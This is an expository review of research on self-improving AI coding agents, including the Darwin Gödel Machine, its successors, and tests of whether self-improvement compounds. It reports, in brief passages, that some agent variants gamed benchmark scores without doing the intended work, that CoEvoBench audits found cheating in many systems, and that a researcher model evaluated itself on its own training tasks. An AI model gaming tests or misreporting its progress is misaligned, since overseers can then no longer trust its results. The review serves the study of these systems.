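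After 20 to 30 generations, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A rival method with one fixed instruction for rewriting prompts reached 80.2%, and a well-known human-written prompt scored 60.5% with the same model. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". An earlier automatic method had levelled off after three rounds, whereas Fernando and colleagues report that scores in a typical Promptbreeder run kept rising to the end. Removing any self-referential part lowered the score in nearly every case. However, rewriting the problem description at the start helped most, and that happens before any evolution. The model, the number and order of the prompts, and the rule for choosing winners all stay fixed.

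*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes a method in which a model writes whole agents in code, so it can invent new workflows as well as new prompts. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, writes a new agent, tests it and adds it to the archive. The archive starts with agents that people designed. The new agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

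After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on maths questions in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed one. On reading comprehension the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. On graduate-level science questions they were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer the science questions, in which case no scaffold could have helped much.

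The search also relied on stepping stones, ideas that did not score well at first but proved useful later. In a separate 25-round run on visual puzzles, the best agent combined such ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. But the meta agent never changes, so the system does not get better at designing agents, even as the agents themselves improve. Hu and colleagues leave improving the meta agent to future work.

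Two later systems modify their own code. Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single program that both solves tasks and modifies itself. Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks it practises on do not always require the skills that self-modification needs. An agent could become much better at maths problems and no better at editing its own code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by practising on programming tasks while editing its own codebase. Zhang and colleagues describe its search as hill-climbing, because each new version builds on the best one so far. That rule stays fixed, and it can make the search miss stepping stones, which are versions that score lower but could lead to better ones.

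### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines a coding agent that edits its own code with an archive of earlier agents. Clune is one of its senior authors. It starts with one deliberately basic agent, which runs on a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites files, but only whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

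1. Choose parents from the archive.
2. Show a separate model, OpenAI's o1, a record of a task that the parent failed. o1 proposes one general improvement and describes it in the form of a software issue.
3. Have the parent carry out the improvement on a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and discard it if it can no longer edit code.
5. Test it on 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive faces another 140.
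6. Add every working child to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The staged tests in the SWE-bench experiment described below save money by giving the full 200 tasks only to agents that look strong. They also make the top scores more reliable, because an agent's result on the same task can vary between attempts.

The rule for choosing parents balances quality against neglect. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight is

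$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table shows the result for a made-up archive of three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent, A, is not the most likely choice, because the system has already tried building on it four times. Even C has a one in nine chance of being chosen. The second factor is called a novelty bonus, but it depends only on how many children an agent has. Unlike novelty search, the system has no behaviour descriptor and does not measure how different two agents are.

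Zhang and colleagues chose programming tasks because an agent that gets better at them should also get better at rewriting its own Python code. This assumption is plausible but only partly true of the experiments. The model o1 chose what to improve, which is a large part of the job. In one of the two experiments, the agents used Claude to rewrite themselves but o3-mini for the benchmark tasks.

### What it achieved

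Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Java.

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, so much of its apparent lead came from its results on that small sample. This is expected when a search tests dozens of agents and picks the highest scorer. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search, but luck matters less with 200 tasks.

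The changes were sensible engineering. The agent gained the ability to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. It began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Another change made it retry, up to a total of three attempts, if its solution was empty or altered only test files. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that always kept the higher scorer would have dropped both.

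OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced by April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a crude scaffold and roughly matched OpenHands, which people had designed by hand. On Polyglot it did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year. Closed commercial systems still scored higher on SWE-bench.

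In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' summary of the work, Sakana AI reports that some variants raised a score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the design removed. In one version, the original agent made all the modifications, as the fixed meta agent does in Hu and colleagues' system, so improved agents never made any themselves. A second version had no archive, and each modification started from the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always picked the best agent as the parent, to imitate the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

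| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, the score rose only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, because one bad modification made every later one harder. STOP has the same weakness. Always choosing the best agent also lowered the SWE-bench score by about 10 points, which supports the argument for stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley made with mazes.

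Self-modification also helped, but most of the gain occurred without it. When the original agent did all the editing, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. These gains came early and then tapered off, while the full system went on improving. There is also direct evidence that the improved agents were better editors, since 51.3% of the full system's children (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) when the original agent did the editing.

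One weakness of the comparison is that the versions had the same number of iterations but different budgets. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, whereas a run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. The full system cost more partly because it was more successful, since working agents are tested on more tasks and 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Still, the two cheaper versions might have closed some of the gap with twice the money. Another weakness is the small number of runs, since SWE-bench is expensive to repeat. On the Polyglot search tasks, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there is repeatable.

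### Do the improvements carry over?

If the search had only fitted its scaffold to one model or one set of tasks, the gains should disappear on others. Overfitting is a concern here because the prompt asking o1 to diagnose a failed SWE-bench task included the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never sees while solving the task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no sign of answers hard-coded into the agents.

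Most of the transfer results are reassuring. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same new model. With o3-mini, the two agents scored 33.0% and 23.0%. The SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent from the Polyglot run. An agent from a run that used only Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one from a run that used exercises in all the languages.

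Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The Polyglot agent, which the search had tested with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Polyglot only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. On SWE-bench, the agent scored 24.5%, against 20.0% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues count all of these results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot gains of just over a point are too small to support that. The Polyglot search may have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude did not.

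### What stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools, its prompts and its workflow. It cannot change three other parts of the process:

- the weights of the language model, which Zhang and colleagues leave out because training a model is expensive and complicated, although they imagine later versions rewriting their own training code;
- the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which sit outside the code that agents may edit;
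- the benchmark, which decides what counts as better.

The frozen model is probably the tightest limit on improvement. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the human designers of OpenHands reached about 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changing the model then added 9.5 points without any further search. This evidence is only suggestive, because two scaffolds with similar scores don't establish a ceiling. Theory can address that question more directly. Zhang and colleagues agree that the Darwin Gödel Machine is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying" model.

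The fixed benchmark also limits the search. The rule for choosing parents excludes any agent with a perfect score, which makes sense because the benchmark could not measure an improvement on it. If every agent in the archive reached 100%, the search would have no parents left to choose. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new tasks alongside the agents, as POET does with obstacle courses. The agents would then no longer be tied to one objective, which is closer to the idea of open-ended search.

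The archive made the most difference to the result, but it follows fixed search rules that people designed and the system cannot improve. The Gödel machine was more ambitious, since it could rewrite even its own method of searching for rewrites.

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a step towards "self-accelerating" AI. The best score rose over 80 iterations, but that does not show that the improvements compound, which would have to be tested specifically. They leave open whether a longer run would keep improving and eventually overtake the best closed systems, and they expect further progress to need better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power.

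## Tests of whether self-improvement compounds

Self-improvement compounds only if later versions of a system make better changes than earlier versions would have made from the same starting point. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rising score does not show this, because a system that never got better at making changes could produce the same curve by accumulating sensible ones.

The direct way to test whether self-improvement compounds is to freeze the part of the system that edits code, give it a weak agent, and measure how much the agent's score rises in a fixed number of attempts. If the original editor takes an agent from 20 to 30 points in 50 attempts, and an editor from the end of a long run takes an identical agent from 20 to 40, the later editor is twice as good at improving agents. This would not establish compounding, because the next editors might level off, with gains of 22, 22.5 and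 22.6 points. Establishing it would require testing several successive editors and finding that the gains keep growing without leveling off.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high test scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high-scoring agent can have descendants that go nowhere, while a weaker one can found a line that goes much further. The group, which includes Schmidhuber, first released the work in October 2025. They borrow the biological term clade, meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants, and define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends:

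$$\text{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\Big]$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the clade of agent *a* at the end of the search, *U* is the benchmark score, and the average is over the possible random outcomes of the rest of the search. Wang and colleagues prove that a program given the exact value of this number could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The proof assumes a much simpler setting than Schmidhuber's, in which only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, and each self-edit uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none.

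The number can't be known in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the results of every test run so far on agents in the clade. The table shows this calculation for two made-up agents.

| Agent | Its own tests | First child | Second child | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30, or 60% |

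A search guided by each agent's own score would build on A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine prefers B. To leave some room for exploration, it draws a random number for each agent and edits the agent with the highest draw:

$$x_a\sim\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+S_a),\ \tau(1+F_a)\big)$$

*S*ₐ and *F*ₐ are the numbers of tests that the agent's clade has passed and failed. Draws from the Beta distribution fall between 0 and 1 and cluster around the pooled success rate, more tightly as the number of tests grows. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the choice becomes less random towards the end. If the choice were only between A and B, A would be chosen about 6% of the time at the start of the search and, with the same results, about 1.5% of the time halfway through.

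The program decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. It creates one only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Because it runs tests one at a time, it can stop testing a weak agent early.

Wang and colleagues checked their premise on finished searches by finding the best score among each agent's descendants. On SWE-bench Verified, this score had a correlation of 0.78 with the pooled estimate and 0.29 with the measure the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to pick promising parents. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.38. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the gap on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller, with 0.51 for the pooled estimate and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure.

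They then compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, giving each the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

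The two Gödel machines' scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by two tasks out of 60. A score near 55% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so the comparison can't establish that one method finds better agents. The saving in computing time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench Verified and 347 on Polyglot, while the other machine used 1,231 and 2,385.

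A longer search of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. To see whether the gain was general, Wang and colleagues tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% (one task fewer) for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold running on the same model, GPT-5 mini. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 raised the agent's score to 48.8%, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with 5.3 points from the whole search.

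The search picks better ancestors, but it does not directly measure skill at improving. A child inherits nearly all of its parent's code, so a strong agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) will score high even if no descendant improves on it. A measure of skill at improving would have to subtract the agent's own starting score.

### Learning from more than one failure

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes which agent gets edited, but each edit still responds to a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit that use more of the archive. In one, an agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks, so it can look for a weakness they share. In the other, it sees an attempt at the same task by an agent from a different lineage, so it can adopt whatever worked.

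The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine both had 200 tests and 24 edits, and ran on a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, both started at 68.3%, and the Huxley version reached 73.3% while the Mendel version reached 78.3%. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8%, and the Huxley version reached 77.9% while the Mendel version reached 93.2%. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the starting agent solved 16.7%. The Mendel agent from the Polyglot search solved 26.7% of the sample, but the Huxley agent solved 13.3%, so its Polyglot gains did not carry over.

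The Polyglot gain is too large to be explained by noise in the tests, but it may be partly due to luck in a single search. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lines of descent, the score fell to 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though the reduced system still had one of the two new kinds of edit. Either that edit hurts when used without the other, or repeated searches differ by several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent searches they could run.

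### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what each agent tries to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project also led by Jenny Zhang, removes this restriction by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The model remains frozen, and in the main experiments people also fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

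Letting the meta agent change should matter most outside programming, where getting better at the task doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing code. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. On new papers, the median score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a human-designed reviewer. A version whose meta agent couldn't change stayed at 0.0.

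These figures exaggerate the gain, since a coin toss would get half the decisions right. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Part of the early improvement was therefore learning how to submit an answer. On the robot task, the system also did better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

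Zhang and colleagues then measured skill at improving separately. Their measure, improvement@k, takes a meta agent *M* and a task agent *A*, freezes *M*, and lets it generate up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants:

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A)=\text{score}(A_{\text{best}})-\text{score}(A)$$

*A*_best is the new agent that scores highest on the validation tasks, and both scores come from a separate test set. The measure subtracts the starting score, so it doesn't count the starting agent's existing ability as improvement made by the meta agent.

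The agents were tested on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task neither had seen, with *k* set to 50. Meta agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots had a median gain of 0.630, while the original meta agent gained 0.0. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, moved to the new task in the same way, also gained 0.0. The team then moved each component separately to find out which one was responsible.

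| Taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta agent and task agent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |

The meta agent accounts for almost all of the benefit. This is the best evidence so far that a program can learn general lessons about improving programs. The meta agents had added a record of scores across generations and a memory in which they wrote down what had worked. In one entry, a meta agent wrote that the latest version accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected, and it suggested stricter rules for rejection.

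The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The starting graders also scored 0.0 because of their output format, so a meta agent that reliably fixes the format raises the score a lot in one step. The wide interval for moving only the task agent suggests that at least one of those five runs got past the format problem and did nearly as well as the full transfer. The useful changes are also ones that a program makes only once. Adding a memory helps a system that has none, but adding a second probably helps much less.

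A longer run tested whether the head start lasted. Over 200 rounds with an editable meta agent, the system that began with transferred agents reached 0.640, not significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by the system that began from scratch. If better improvers kept producing still better improvers, the early lead should have grown, but the system that began from scratch nearly caught up. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds while frozen, so 150 more rounds and the ability to rewrite themselves added little.

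Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder as scores rise, which could hide compounding. The human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test, so both systems may have been close to what the frozen model could do. Starting from that grader with a transferred meta agent, the system reached 0.700. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

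### Letting the evaluator improve too

All of these systems keep the same evaluator throughout the search. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, argue that this limits them, because a benchmark can become too easy, agents can learn to exploit it, and some tasks have no benchmark at all. Their system evolves evaluators along with the agents. An evaluator that changed all the time would make scores impossible to compare, so the search runs in stretches called epochs:

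1. Freeze one evaluator and have it score all the agents' work during the epoch.
2. Evolve rival evaluators at the same time, and test them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, replace the evaluator if a rival has done better on the anchor.
4. Delete every score that depended on the old evaluator, and keep the others.
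5. Score old agents again only when the search returns to them.

The anchor is meant to stop agents and evaluators from drifting towards standards that only they share. If *Q* is an evaluator's true score on the anchor and every estimate of it is within η of the truth, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

If estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces. This guarantee applies only to scores on the anchor, which is itself a fixed test. If an evaluator scored perfectly on the anchor, the search could not recognise a better one.

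Iacob and colleagues compared the system with an otherwise identical search with fixed evaluators. The first test used DeepSWE, a recent benchmark of long programming tasks. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, in which the model uses less computation on each answer. DeepSWE has its own automatic tests, so the evolved evaluator, a code reviewer, provided additional scores. At equal cost the two searches performed about equally well, but the one with fixed evaluators then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the other kept improving. The table gives the share of new tasks solved.

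| System | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Evolved with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Evolved with a changing evaluator | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The changing evaluator gave a clear advantage at the low setting, where the better search added 13.3 points. But raising the model's setting from low to high added slightly more, 14.2 points, without any search. At the high setting, the evolved scaffold added only 2.7 points. On Polyglot, the changing evaluator had a smaller advantage over a fixed one (71.7% against 69.9%), though its search used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

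Paper writing has no automatic test, so Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge the results. At similar cost, the reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers from the system with changing evaluators and 21.8% from the system with fixed ones. One of the reviewers came from the system with changing evaluators, but without that reviewer the rates were 42% and 26%, so the advantage does not depend on it. However, acceptance rates varied far more between reviewers than between writers. One reviewer accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5%, and no human reviewed any of them. These results show that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better papers.

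Evolving the evaluators did correct one known fault. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the reviewer being replaced had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer treated both kinds about equally and matched 80% of the human decisions.

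On Olympiad proofs, the gain was slight. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people and 3.73 for the search with fixed evaluators. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4. The human-designed system earned full marks more often than the evolved prover, on 55.0% of attempts compared with 48.3%. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, these two systems had almost the same average, at 4.03 and 4.08.

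Hiding the test is another way to keep a search from exploiting its evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system by Srikanth and colleagues that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. An agent can't tailor its code to questions it has never seen, but the search can still overfit by selecting rewrites that scored well by chance. Suppose it tries 100 rewrites, none of which changes the true success rate of 50%, and scores each on a hidden set of 60 tasks. The highest score will be about 66%. Testing the selected rewrite on a separate set of tasks, used only once, would expose the mistake.

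### Improving a system that has already improved

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can keep making progress on the same system. The model acts as a researcher and tries to improve a small, untrained agent. It can change the agent's scaffold, train the agent's underlying model, or both. It has 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 to spend on a stronger model that helps produce training data. The researcher sees details for some tasks and only scores for others, and the final test uses a third set.

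Five models acted as researchers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each made three attempts in each of five areas, such as repairing software and doing tasks in phone-style apps. Astra did best, raising the weighted average score from 1.1% to 31.2%. A reference system that used a professionally trained version of the same small model and a better scaffold scored 37.4%.

Xiao and colleagues examined 28 improving runs in which an audit had found no cheating. The first step was the largest in 25 of them, and the first new version typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. In runs with at least five versions, the share of new versions that beat the previous best fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the later work. The longest run tried 16 versions, and after a quick series of early gains, only two more beat the previous best.

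This is the opposite of what compounding predicts, although the design makes a large first step likely. The starting agents scored close to zero, partly because the untrained model could not follow the required action format. Fixing that is easy and brings a large gain, as it did in the Hyperagents experiments. The researcher model also stays the same throughout, so the experiment tests whether a fixed researcher can use feedback from an improved system to improve it again, not whether a better researcher would emerge. Any self-referential loop must also be able to use feedback in this way.

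One reason for the slowdown is that improvements to the scaffold and to the model interfere with each other. In one of Astra's runs, training made the agent solve five more tasks. After Astra revised the scaffold, the same trained model solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one, and Astra had to train it again to restore the benefit. Across 35 agents with trained models, replacing the researcher's scaffold with the reference scaffold cut the average score from 19.8% to 2.6%. Because the gains depend on each other, they don't add up, and part of each new round goes to recovering earlier gains.

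The weaker researchers also judged their own work badly. Qwen3.8-max often compared versions on the same tasks it had used for training, which made memorised answers look like progress. When training failed, it adjusted the data and trained again, whereas Astra gave up on training after one poor result. Cheating was also a problem, since only 53 of the 75 systems built on the main target model passed the audit without an integrity issue.

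### Comparison with newer models

AI companies were releasing stronger models while these searches were improving scaffolds, and SWE-bench Verified can be used to roughly compare the two. The first row below uses 200 tasks, and the others use the same set of 60.

| Search | Model doing the tasks | Before search | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
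| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The starting agent in the last row beat the finished agent in the second by almost 12 points, so skipping the Huxley search and waiting for the newer model would have given a better result. The gains from search also shrank from 30 points to 17 and then 10, although each search removed a similar share of the remaining failures, between 28% and 38%. The table shows no sign that one search made the next more productive, but these searches did not test that, since the Mendel search did not start from the Huxley search's best agent and had a quarter as many tests.

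A better scaffold is still useful when a new model arrives. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the scaffold they had evolved with the small Qwen model, DeepSeek's score rose from 45.0% to 75.0%. The unevolved scaffold had suited DeepSeek much worse than it suited Qwen, so much of this gain may come from removing an obstacle specific to DeepSeek.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also less informative than they look. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty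 tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that writes only correct code could therefore score well below 100%, and some gains near the top of the scale may come from guessing what will pass a faulty test. Newer models may also outscore older ones partly because they have seen more of the problems.

### How long a test would have to be

Compounding is hard to detect on small task sets. Suppose one system gains 2 points in every round, and another gains 2 points in the first round, then 10% more in each round than in the one before. After five rounds they have gained 10 and 12.2 points. On 60 tasks the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 9 points, which is too large to tell the two systems apart. The gap between them reaches twice the standard error after about 12 successful rounds on 60 tasks, or about eight on 500.

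Most of these experiments could easily miss a modest acceleration. The Mendel search made only 24 edits, spread over different lines of descent, and many edits in such a search fail. Hyperagents has the most careful design of the group, with up to 200 rounds and five repetitions of each method, but its grading scores were already near those of the human-designed grader. With only five pairs of runs, an exact version of the statistical test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual 5% threshold only if it is one-sided and every pair differs in the same direction.

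Running more rounds would not be enough to show whether self-improvement compounds, because a percentage score cannot rise above 100. A system that starts at 20% and gains 2 points in the first round, with the gain growing by 10% each round, would reach 100% in about 17 rounds, and the score could not show any acceleration after that. A better test would use tasks whose difficulty has no upper limit, and would apply improvement@k to meta agents saved at several points in one long run, with the same weak task agent each time. Zhang and colleagues compared the original meta agent with later ones, which gives two points on the curve, but at least three are needed to see whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

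## Theory: fixed and expanding spaces of possibility

A search's representation space is the set of all designs its encoding can express. This set may be limited, just as a percentage score is. If it is finite, the search must eventually run out of new designs, and we can show this with simple arithmetic, without running the search. It is harder to establish whether the limit matters in practice and whether a system that rewrites itself can raise it.

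### Counting the designs

If each design is a string of *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possible designs, because each extra bit doubles the number. Three bits allow eight designs, from 000 to 111, and a search that has produced all eight can only repeat itself. The same limit applies to any search method and any encoding of fixed size, because a computer stores every such encoding as bits. The table shows how long a program would take to try every design at a billion per second.

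| Bits | Possible designs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | A millionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A fixed-length encoding allows only finitely many strings, but for almost any encoding that researchers use, this limit has no practical effect. Even 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allow more strings than a system producing a trillion per second could generate in 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, therefore separate theoretical from effective open-endedness, much as Hughes and colleagues separate infinite from finite open-endedness. An effectively open-ended system produces enough novelty for practical purposes in the physical world.

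A huge number of designs does not guarantee much useful novelty, however, as the maze grid with 281 trillion squares showed. Counting gives an upper limit on distinct designs, but the differences that matter can run out much sooner.

### Novelty that changes the description

Banzhaf and colleagues classify novelty by what an observer has to change to describe it. The observer starts with a model, which lists the kinds of thing in the system and how they behave. A meta-model is the set of concepts from which the observer could build this model and many others. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adopts the scheme but renames the categories, because "innovation" and "emergence" already have many other meanings. His examples come from a simulated world of evolving creatures.

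| Taylor's term | Banzhaf's term | What the observer must change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Variation | Nothing | Limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | Innovation | The model | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | Emergence | The meta-model | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts an endless supply of variation as open-ended, because a fixed space can be too large to explore within the lifetime of the universe. The two accounts also treat repeated transitions differently. When single cells first join into a larger organism, the observer adds that concept to the meta-model. Banzhaf and colleagues would not count a later transition of the same kind as emergence, since the meta-model already contains the concept. Taylor compares every novelty with the initial description, so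 the later transition still counts, because it too opens up new possibilities.

These classifications are not theorems, and they depend on how the system is described. For example, some *E. coli* evolved to eat citrate. If a model lists glucose as the only food, the model has to change to include citrate eating. If it lists every carbon compound in the flask, each with an uptake rate, then evolution only raised one rate from zero and the model can stay the same.

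The scheme is more useful for explaining why simulations stall. Taylor concludes that improving the standard ingredients of evolution (building an organism from its genes, selecting it, and copying it with variation) helps only with exploratory novelty. The other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. It helps if a part can act in more than one domain, as a feather both keeps an animal warm and pushes against air, or if parts do something together that none does alone. A longer genome makes the space larger, but it adds new kinds of organism only if the extra genes can specify new traits. A genome of fixed length, however, can sometimes produce transformational novelty for a very long time.

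### Systems whose rules change

A closed, deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, study this in elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A row of *w* cells has 2ʷ states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ʷ steps, or 1,024 steps for ten cells. Because the same state always leads to the same next state, the row then repeats the same cycle forever.

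Adams and colleagues split the system into two parts, an "organism" and an "environment", and let the organism's rule change over time. They call the organism open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- its sequence of states or rules runs for longer than 2ʷ steps without repeating;
- no fixed rule could have produced its history.

In their six-state illustration, the organism stays in state 6 for one step and then moves to state 4, which it could not do under a fixed rule.

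They tried three ways of changing the rule, and all three could produce open-ended behaviour. It was most common when the rule depended on the organism's own state, and only that version kept working as the rows grew longer. A program that rewrites its own code also has rules that depend on its state, so the result is mildly encouraging for self-improving systems.

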